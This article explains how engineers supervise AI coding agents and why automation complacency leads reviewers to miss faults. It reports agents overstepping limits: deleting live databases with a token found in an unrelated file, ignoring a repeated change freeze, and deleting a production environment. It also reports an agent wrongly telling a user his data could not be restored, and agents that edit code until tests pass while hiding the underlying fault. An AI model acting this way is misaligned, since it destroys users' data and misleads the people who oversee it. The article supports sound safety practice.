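# Supervising AI coding agents in everyday software work, and automation complacency

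## Coding agents and the points at which people oversee them

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task from a person and plans the work, edits files, and runs commands and tests on its own. Earlier AI tools for programmers suggested the next few lines of code while a person typed, whereas an agent can turn a sentence of plain English into a finished change. Well-known products include Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

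Engineers and their managers oversee coding agents by setting limits before a run, approving actions during it, and reviewing the output. They do this many times a day, and the agent's work is usually fine. That good record is a hazard because people who have repeatedly seen an automated system get things right tend to check it less than its risks warrant. Researchers call this tendency automation complacency.

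### One task, from instruction to release

Suppose an online shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared collection of files with a full history of changes. One file holds the billing function, which charges a customer and records the payment. An engineer types an instruction asking the agent to let support staff refund all or part of a payment to the customer's balance with the shop.

The agent first searches the repository for the payment code and reads it, along with any file of standing instructions the team keeps there for agents. Then it drafts a plan to write a refund function next to the billing function, add a database table to record refunds, and write tests. The engineer can correct this plan before any code exists. *Position*, a paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on what research into coding agents neglects about the people who use them, describes a clarification loop at this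 point, in which the agent asks about whatever the instruction left open. Here it might ask whether large refunds need a supervisor's approval; otherwise, it will assume an answer.

The agent then edits files and runs commands. An edit changes the text of a file, and the engineer can easily reverse it. A command tells the computer to do something, such as run a program, install a library or delete a folder, and some commands can't be undone. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched a developer lose a test log while reading it, because the agent had run new tests that nobody requested. For this reason, many agents stop before certain commands and show a permission prompt, a request that the person approves or refuses. It would make sense to show one before the command that adds a refunds table to the shop's database. Under a setting called auto-approve, the agent goes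 ahead without asking each time.

The agent also runs tests, which are short programs that feed the code a known input and compare the result with the expected one. When a test fails, the agent reads the error, edits the code and tries again. What the engineer gets at the end is a diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. Part of the diff for refunds might look like this:

```
  def record_payment(payment):
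-     payment.status = "closed"
+     payment.status = "paid"
+
+ def refund(payment, amount):
+     if amount > payment.amount:
+         raise ValueError("Refund is larger than the payment")
+     payment.customer.balance += amount
+     save_refund(payment, amount)
```

The change removes the lines marked with a minus sign and adds the lines marked with a plus sign. The old code marked every payment as closed, while the new code leaves payments open to refunds. The new function rejects any refund larger than the payment. Otherwise, it credits the customer and saves a record.

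The agent or the engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code once someone has reviewed it. This usually triggers automated checks, programs that run on the change and report pass or fail. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* lists typical ones: a search for leftover "to-do" notes, a check of the code's layout, and tests that the new code has not broken existing functions or connected services. A reviewer reads the diff and asks for changes or approves it, and someone merges the approved change into the shared code. The team then releases the merged code to customers. Some teams do this automatically after each merge, which makes approving the pull request the last decision a person makes.

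The refund function above has a fault. Suppose a customer paid 100, a support worker refunds 60, and a colleague who doesn't know about it refunds another 60. Each refund is smaller than the payment, so the function allows both, and the shop returns 120. If the agent's tests try one refund of 40, which should go through, and one of 120, which should not, every check passes. A fault that gets past the automated checks is called a silent defect. A reader could find this one from the diff, but would have to think of a second refund, and nothing in the diff refers to one. The passing tests offer little reassurance because the same agent wrote them. Wang and colleagues point out that tests written alongside the code by the same AI are no longer independent evidence about it.

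An engineer can have more than one of these tasks running at once. Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, gives the example of one agent fixing a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. Orchestration means running several agents on parts of one job, with a person or another agent assigning the parts and collecting the results. For refunds, one agent might write the billing code and another the screen that support staff use. Somebody then has to check that both pieces use the same definition of a refund.

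### Four forms of oversight

A person can step in at several points in the refund task. To learn which of these points developers use, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, though on separate teams. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, and two were engineering managers. The researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work. The table gives the purpose of each form and illustrates it with the refund task.

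| Form | What it is for | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Drawing boundaries for the agent and setting it up so that it fails less | The engineer bars commands that touch the live payments database |
| Planning together | Settling the requirements before code exists, which also makes later review easier | Engineer and agent agree that refunds can be partial and go to the customer's balance |
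| Monitoring during the run | Keeping the agent to the plan and noticing when it is stuck | The engineer stops the agent when it starts to rewrite the checkout page |
| Review afterwards | Making sure that the result is correct and that the agent took an acceptable route to it | The engineer reads the diff, runs the tests and tries a refund by hand |

Two of the four happen before the agent writes any code. Earlier research on oversight dealt mostly with watching and reviewing, and the authors consider this preparatory work their main addition to it. Some of the developers spent long hours on configuration, while others kept the default settings.

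Participants talked about review more than any other form of oversight. How strictly they reviewed code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Several used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

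Participants rarely monitored the agent during a run. Most never looked at its reasoning trace, the text a model generates as it reasons before or between actions, and those who did mostly skimmed it. A few relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One said that after half an hour or an hour in the same conversation, the agent began doing things he had not asked for.

The study attributes this to the small size of the tasks. Participants cut production work into pieces that an agent could finish, in one developer's estimate, within a "few dozen seconds to a minute". A run that short leaves hardly anything to monitor, so the developer may as well wait and read the result. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes did occur, but mainly in prototype work or among the heaviest users. The study's most important limit, which it acknowledges, is that the finding does not show how people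 oversee an agent that works for an afternoon. It also notes that a single company was heavily represented in the sample, and that most participants had generous budgets, so the cost of running agents hardly affected their choices.

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly follow the order of the questions, as the authors acknowledge. The interviews also rely on developers' own accounts of what they do, and a developer who believes that he reads every line may not always do so.

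### What observers saw in 2025

Researchers observed developers at work in two studies from the same year, and the findings on monitoring in one of them seem to contradict the interviews. In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues observed 19 professional developers from one company using the Cursor agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in projects to which they had already contributed. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and solved 16 of the other 29 to their own satisfaction. They followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. When a response changed code, they then reviewed the diff 67% of the time. For 23% of prompts, their only check was watching the agent work.

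The way the researchers counted probably matters more than inexperience in explaining all this watching. Most of these developers had never used an agent before, but the three who had already used Cursor followed it just as closely when it was changing code. The researchers' category covers "waiting for" the agent as well as following its steps, so a developer who sat idle until it finished would count as following live. The participants were also thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher and had no other work to turn to. The 84% is best read as a measure of whether people were present while the agent ran, not of how closely they checked it.

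For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI's output without carefully reviewing the code. Nine of the 13 observed developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in their own area of expertise. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read the code. They monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent for explanations.

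An engineer who does not know a field is the least able to judge code in it and, in this small sample, was also less likely to read it. The sessions confirm the interview findings on task size. Participants had the agent carry out a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and two developers with plans of about 70 steps never let it do more than six at a time. Using several agents was already fairly common, with 31 of the 99 survey respondents reporting it, but enthusiasts are over-represented because the researchers recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub.

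The three studies suggest that careful practice in 2025 involved short tasks, frequent checks, and a person who usually knew the code. None of them counted the faults that reviewers missed, so they don't establish how well this oversight worked.

### How much code agents now write

The volume has grown a great deal since then. GitHub, the largest site for storing and reviewing code, publishes an annual report on its own data. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests on the site in September 2026 started from an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share may be higher. It also counts pull requests rather than lines of code, and a person may have rewritten much of a draft before merging it. Agent-started pull requests are more likely than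 others to change several files (87% against 79%), which tends to give the reviewer more to read.

Pull requests with agent involvement have also become more likely to be merged. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the same GitHub report, gives the share that people merged within two weeks. In February it was 83% for pull requests with agent involvement and about 86% for the rest. By September the share had risen to 90% for those with agent involvement and stayed at about 86% for the others. Either better agents or reviewers who had stopped looking closely could explain this reversal, and we can't tell which from merge rates.

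Surveys and company statements suggest the same, though less precisely. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the code they had produced at work the previous month. According to @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, they estimated that, on average, agents had generated 47% of it entirely, while they had written 38% themselves with AI help and 27% without any AI. (The sum exceeds 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Developers with six or more years of experience were more likely than juniors to hand over more than four-fifths of their code.

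In April 2026, Google put the share of its new code that AI generates and engineers then review at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Anthropic's finance chief has claimed more than 90% for his company. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, Thubron compares such claims and warns that they are not always comparable, since some refer to new code and others to shipped code or to any work with AI assistance. The claims also come from companies that sell AI or want to look advanced in using it, so the GitHub count is better evidence of a trend.

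The kind of work agents do has changed along with the amount. Activity on GitHub jumped around June 2026. According to @IT, this coincided with agents that keep track of a job over several days and coordinate specialised agents, and with wider use of agents that run on remote servers. Use of GitHub's own remote agent grew by 230% in a year, compared with 85% for the chat-window version. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could skip monitoring because a run was over in a minute. Runs that short probably make up a smaller share of the work now than they did in 2025.

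### Which decisions fall to the engineer and which to the manager

The engineer who gives the agent a task makes the decisions that depend on the task's details. In the refund example, this engineer decides how to word the instruction, how much to hand over at once, whether the plan is sound, whether to allow the database command, when to stop the run, and whether the diff is good enough to propose. A second engineer often decides whether to approve the pull request. Each of these decisions requires knowing what a refund should do in this shop.

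Managers set the conditions for those decisions by choosing which agents a team may use and on which code, what an agent may do without asking, whether a change to billing needs a second reviewer, and how much working time goes to review. Companies differ in which decisions they leave to engineers, and sometimes neither the engineer nor the engineer's own manager decides. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had also picked the model.

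Managers also set targets for how much AI their engineers use. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs reports from internal Meta documents that some teams were supposed to have 65% of their engineers using AI to write more than three-quarters of their committed code in the first half of 2026. Such a target is likely to increase the amount of code to check, and the engineers who check it can't give themselves more hours to do so. If the manager doesn't set that time aside, the reviewer of the refund change has only a few minutes to think of the second refund.

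## How habitual trust makes people miss faults

An engineer who has merged two hundred sound changes from a coding agent has good reason to expect the next one to be sound. That expectation can lead to automation complacency, which means checking less than the risks warrant. For example, the engineer may not open the diff at all. It can also lead to *automation bias*, which means following the system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In that case, the engineer may open the diff but accept the agent's summary as proof that the change works.

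People who rely on automation in these ways make errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act on a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a reviewer approves the refund function because every check passed, and the shop pays a customer back twice. An error of commission is a wrong action that the system recommended. For example, the agent reports that a failing test of the billing function is out of date, and the engineer deletes the test without reading it, although it was correct. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), complacency mostly leads to omissions, whereas automation bias leads to both kinds of error.

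### The cockpit experiments

The classic evidence that complacency makes people miss things comes from a PC-based flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do three tasks at once in four half-hour sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and monitored a set of gauges. An automated system did most of the gauge monitoring.

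*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment with the same three tasks. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of four gauges malfunctioned and its pointer moved off centre. If the automation detected this, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. A code reviewer is in much the same position when a defect is there to find but every check has passed.

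For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the comparison group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. On average, the automation therefore left both groups the same number of malfunctions to find.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From the second block on, the people with changeable automation caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The 1993 paper also reports a substantial gap after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers shut the automation off, so participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. The constant group then improved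 but never reached the other group's level.

How often the automation failed made little difference. People whose system missed seven of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as people whose system missed two, although the subgroups were so small that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Consistency mattered more than the failure rate, as the researchers had predicted from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that every similar encounter strengthens that view.

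Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The researchers told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching its misses. Both groups heard the same instructions, so obedience can't explain the gap between them. The two groups also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the more successful group wasn't neglecting its other work.

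In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the gauges as their only task. They detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. The malfunctions were easy to see, and people missed them only when they also had to attend to other work.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued from the psychology of attention that watching over a reliable machine is close to impossible. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. People will not do that well either if the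 alarm has worked acceptably for a long time. Operators were traditionally made to keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise fill in a compulsory checklist on every pull request without noticing what is in the code.

She found a deeper problem in the reason for automating. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the controller works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator can't verify each decision and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. Code review is easier because a diff doesn't change while someone reads it, so a patient reviewer can work through it. But a reviewer with ten agent-written pull requests to clear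 before lunch is likely to judge only whether each one seems acceptable.

Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass can similarly hide a fault if its edits remove the symptom but not the cause.

People who only watch also know less about what is going on. Plant operators who ran a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. Human-factors researchers, Endsley and Kiris (1995) among them, describe such a person as "out of the loop". Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) note in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of how people oversee AI agents, that people may be less able to understand a system's state or intervene effectively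 at high levels of automation. An engineer who wrote the billing code by hand probably knows that two support workers can open the same payment, but one who has only approved changes to that code may never have had to find out.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias together, as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. This fits the finding that people caught the failures when they had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both phenomena affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. The claim about training and instructions is strong, but the cockpit experiment supports the part about instructions. The researchers warned participants that the automation would miss things, and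 the constant group still let most of those things pass. A manager's reminder to review carefully after a missed fault is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

Even a reviewer with nothing else to do tends to miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, helps to explain why. Suppose each change arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, measured on an invented scale. Sound changes average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well the reviewer can tell faulty changes from sound ones. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. The *base rate* is the share of changes that contain a fault.

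With sensitivity fixed at 2, a higher criterion means fewer needless objections and more missed faults. Which criterion produces the fewest wrong calls depends on the base rate:

| Criterion | Faults missed | Sound changes questioned | Wrong calls per 100 changes if 50 are faulty | Wrong calls per 100 changes if 1 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 26 | 3 |
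| 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 45 | 1 |

When half the changes are faulty, a criterion of 1 works best, where the criterion is how suspicious a change must look before the reader objects. When one change in 100 is faulty, the same criterion produces about 16 needless objections for every fault, and a reader who is tired of being wrong will raise it. At 3.3, the reader rarely objects needlessly but misses nine faults out of ten, despite being as able as before to tell good code from bad.

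This adjustment would be sensible if a missed fault did no more harm than a needless objection, but in code that handles money it usually does far more. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion returns to 1, even when only one change in 100 is faulty. A reviewer who tries to minimize the number of mistakes rather than the harm they do will set the criterion much too high.

In experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*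 cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, as well as in drivers looking for hazards on the road.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that studies consistently find the misses come mainly from a shift in criterion, with little change in sensitivity. A leading account they describe adds a threshold for how long a person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, they inspect less of the image and never look at many of the targets they miss. The equivalent in code review would be a reader who skims the first two files of a nine-file diff, finds nothing wrong and approves the whole diff.

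Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They examined how often 60 participants' minds wandered as they searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. The cause matters for remedies because reviewers can't simply decide to stop daydreaming, the way they can decide to raise more objections. On either explanation, faults become easier to miss as a coding agent improves and makes fewer of them.

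How strongly the effect applies to code is less certain. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers who question a sound change soon hear from its author why it is fine, but those who approve a faulty one may hear nothing for months. In other experiments, feedback that emphasised misses made participants more willing to report a target, so feedback that leaves out misses ought to make reviewers less willing to object.

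### Whether checking less is a fault or an economy

Moray and Inagaki argued that checking less may be perfectly rational rather than a weakness. Anyone watching several instruments must look away from each of them some of the time, so even an optimal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. A missed fault is therefore not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal monitor would look and show that the person looked less often.

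The objection applies to the cockpit experiments because Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from how many failures people caught, without an optimal rate of looking to compare against. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a similar simulation and found that the way with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties for their monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency.

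Looking at the gauges less does not seem to have been an efficient use of the constant group's attention. If it had been, the attention saved should have improved their performance on something else. The group with changeable automation caught far more failures and did just as well with the joystick and the fuel, so the constant group could apparently have caught more without doing measurably worse on those tasks. Participants who were using their attention efficiently would also have watched a system that missed seven malfunctions in 16 more closely than one that missed two, and their detection rates give no sign that they did.

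The constant group probably did detect fewer faults than it could have. It is less clear that growing trust was the reason, since the group's detection rate stayed low from early on, which doesn't look like a gradual decline. Moray and Inagaki are right about the standard, and older definitions already allowed for it. A 1976 NASA coding manual, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, ties complacency to an "unjustified assumption" that a system is in a satisfactory state. An engineer who stops checking because checks are no longer worth the effort is not complacent, so applying the term requires a way to tell when a check is worthwhile.

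### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change contains a fault, d is the chance that the check finds a fault if there is one, L is the loss averted by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a review takes about ten minutes of an engineer who costs $90 an hour, so it costs $15, and that it finds 40% of faults, each of which would cost the company $5,000. If 2% of the agent's changes are faulty, a review is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40, which is more than it costs. If 0.5% are faulty, it is worth only $10. The break-even fault rate is 0.75%, and an engineer who stops reviewing when the rate falls below that saves the company money.

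The calculation is easy, but the engineer has to estimate p, and the estimate can go out of date. Suppose p was 0.5% while the agent did small, familiar jobs, and the engineer rightly stopped reviewing. When the engineer starts handing over larger jobs, p rises to 2%, and the agent produces about four faults in the next 200 changes. Reviewing all of them would have cost $3,000 and averted $8,000 in losses, so the outdated estimate costs the shop $5,000. An engineer who keeps reviewing after p has fallen to 0.5% wastes only $1,000 over the same number of changes.

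People tend to overestimate how much a run of good changes shows about an agent. An agent with a 2% fault rate has a 36% chance of producing 50 good changes in a row, and one with a 0.5% fault rate has a 78% chance. Such a run is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has the lower fault rate.

Reviews that miss most faults also lead reviewers to underestimate the agent's fault rate. With p at 2% and d at 0.4, a reviewer finds faults in only 0.8% of changes. If the reviewer takes 0.8% as the agent's fault rate, a review seems to be worth $16, barely more than its cost, rather than its true $40. An engineer who has stopped reviewing finds no faults, so the estimate stays where it was until a customer complains. Probably the most important difference between reviewing less as a deliberate saving and doing so out of habit is whether the engineer can still tell when the reasons for it no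 longer apply. Someone can cut back for excellent reasons and lose that ability by doing so.

Giving every change the same amount of review causes trouble when L, the cost of a fault, varies. Suppose one change in ten touches billing, where a fault would cost $45,500, and the other nine affect minor screens, where it would cost $500. The average is still $5,000. At a fault rate of 0.5%, reviewing an average change would cost more than it saves, so an engineer who goes by the average will review nothing. But a $15 review saves an average of $91 on the billing change and $1 on each of the others. For every ten changes, reviewing all of them loses $50, while reviewing only the billing change gains $76.

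In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, participants said they checked important work more closely and accepted low-stakes output more readily. They also saw less value in further checking once the AI had done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Several realised only when something went visibly wrong that they had not been checking, so although checking less could be a sensible choice, they do not seem to have made it deliberately.

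Search experiments also suggest that importance alone may not keep people alert. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often targets appeared affected performance more than the rewards for finding them when the two conflicted. People still found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. Marking the billing code as high-stakes is therefore likely to help its reviewers, but it probably won't cancel out the effect of a long run of good changes.

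The rule leaves out what a reviewer learns about how the code works and what the agent tends to get wrong, so a review can be worth more than the faults it finds. The value of d also varies. A hurried reader finds fewer faults, and if the low-prevalence effect carries over to code, d falls as p falls, so reviews of the best agents are the least likely to find anything.

### From the cockpit to the code

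The cockpit results depended on divided attention, which is also common in coding work. Engineers usually turn to something else while an agent runs, and nearly a third of the respondents in Huang and colleagues' survey used several agents. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

A coding agent is more reliable at some tasks than at others, and its reliability changes whenever its maker releases a new model. Participants stayed alert when their automation's reliability varied, but they could see that it was failing when a pointer moved off centre. When an agent's faults produce no visible sign, an engineer may assume that its reliability is constant.

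The cockpit automation also missed at least one malfunction in eight, a failure rate far higher than most engineers would tolerate. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, but they were extrapolating from their results.

A participant had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, whereas a diff stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer likes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between laboratory tests of vigilance, in which the signal soon disappears, and medical screening, in which the image remains until the expert moves on. Reading code is closer to screening, so the reviewer has a better chance of noticing a fault, but trained radiologists still miss rare targets in images that stay on the screen.

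The largest difference is that a fault in code can be harder to recognise than one on a gauge. Anyone who looked at the right gauge could see that its pointer was off centre, which is why people did so well when monitoring was their only task. A reviewer can read a faulty line of code and see nothing wrong with it. In a controlled experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Reducing other work would help engineers who aren't checking the code, but it may do much less for those who check it without knowing what to look for.

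## Setting limits and agreeing a plan before the agent starts

Limits an engineer sets before a run still work when the engineer's attention slips. An agent with no password for a shop's live database can't delete customer records there, even if nobody is watching. But limits take time to set up, and an agent confined too tightly can't do its job, so the engineer has to decide how much protection to set up for each task.

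### Sort the task by what a mistake would do

To sort a task, the engineer asks whether anyone could undo a mistake and how many people or systems it would reach. The answers give a rough idea of L, the loss from a fault in the previous section's rule. Here are four tasks at the online shop:

| Task | Can someone undo a mistake? | How far could it reach? | Limits before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
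| Renaming a private function | Yes, by restoring the old text | One part of the code | Access to a copy of the repository |
| Changing a payment calculation | The code, yes; the wrong charges, only one by one | Every customer who pays after release | Invented payments only, a written plan, a second reviewer |
| Altering a test database | Yes, if the team can rebuild it | The engineers who share it | Access to the test database and nothing live |
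| Deleting live records | Only from a backup that survives the deletion | Those customers, and every feature that uses their records | The agent drafts the command; a person runs it |

Only the code around a private function can use it. If the agent renames the function and misses a place where the old name appears, a test will probably fail, and the engineer can restore the old text in seconds.

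An edit to the payment calculation is easy to reverse, but customers may have paid the wrong amount before anyone reverses it. If the shop takes 4,000 payments a day and nobody notices the fault for three days, it has 12,000 payments to correct. The engineer should therefore classify a task by what its changes could do after release, even when the diff is small.

Whether a deletion is reversible can depend on how the agent carries it out. Railway, a company that hosts databases, gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it. Until late April 2026, the same deletion took effect immediately if a program requested it, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An engineer who knew only the website would have wrongly classed the agent's deletion as reversible.

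Nobody will stop to classify every request, so a manager can classify most of them in advance by marking the billing folder and the live database as places where every task needs the full procedure. This also takes the decision away from engineers who have come to trust the agent and may tend to call a task harmless.

### Give the agent only the access the task needs

An agent's access determines what it could do beyond the tasks it is given. Letting it act with the engineer's own permissions is easiest because it requires no set-up.

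Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used this arrangement with its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, and Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was down for 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times cites employees who said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

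Amazon rejects the newspaper's account and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, used to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. It also says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The Decoder reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times also described a second incident, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

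The two accounts differ on who or what was to blame, but both describe an agent with more access than it should have had. Permissions that let Kiro change the service but not delete its environment would have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. This gives a second person a chance to stop a bad change, but it does not by itself limit what an agent can do once it has access.

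Even narrow permissions fail if the agent can find broader ones. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the live system. It ran into a login mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a long password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data.

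The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, when people arrived to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the rest, as Tom's Hardware reported.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower ones and concedes that Railway's set-up page did not make the choice obvious. Two of these limit which projects a program can reach but not what it can do in them, so a token for the live project might still have allowed the agent to delete its data. The surest limit would have been to keep the token out of any file the agent could read.

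How tightly to limit an agent's access depends partly on how much work the limits create. In TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*, a director at the Software Improvement Group argues that an agent should have no more access than a single defined task requires. Taken literally, this would mean setting new permissions even for renaming a function, and few engineers would keep that up. Two or three standing sets of permissions, matched to how the tasks were sorted, are more realistic. For instance, an agent might get a copy of the repository and a test database for ordinary code work, and a read-only copy of live data for investigating live problems.

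An agent that can't install a library or run the tests leaves those steps to the engineer. A busy engineer may respond by granting far more access than the task needs. Initial limits that people can work within are better than strict ones they will soon remove.

### Keep test systems apart from live ones

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database holding records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

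The agent also wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he restored it himself, Fortune (2025) reports. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and admits that nobody there had imagined it. Separate databases, with the agent confined to the test one, would have prevented the deletion however the agent interpreted the warnings.

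Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded along the same lines in a post quoted by NDTV. He called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", promised a refund and said that the team was working to separate the databases. Replit's current documentation describes a test database and a live one, whose data the agent can read but not modify. When the user publishes the app, changes to the test database's structure reach the live one, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves these changes without reading them could still lose data.

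A team with a separate test database can fill it with invented records or a copy of live data. Invented records are safe but may lack the oddities of real ones, such as a customer with two accounts. A copy of live data includes these oddities but exposes customers' details to anyone who uses the test system. The agent may also send those details to its provider. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues raised this concern about customer data.

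Separation is usually cheap compared with the loss it prevents. If it takes four hours to set up, it costs $360 at the $90 an hour assumed earlier. Lemkin's 100 lost hours would cost $9,000 at the same rate, so separation saves money on average if it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than 4 percentage points.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains that he was using Claude Code to move a small website to AWS in February 2026. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the systems that ran his online course platform, but he rejected the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

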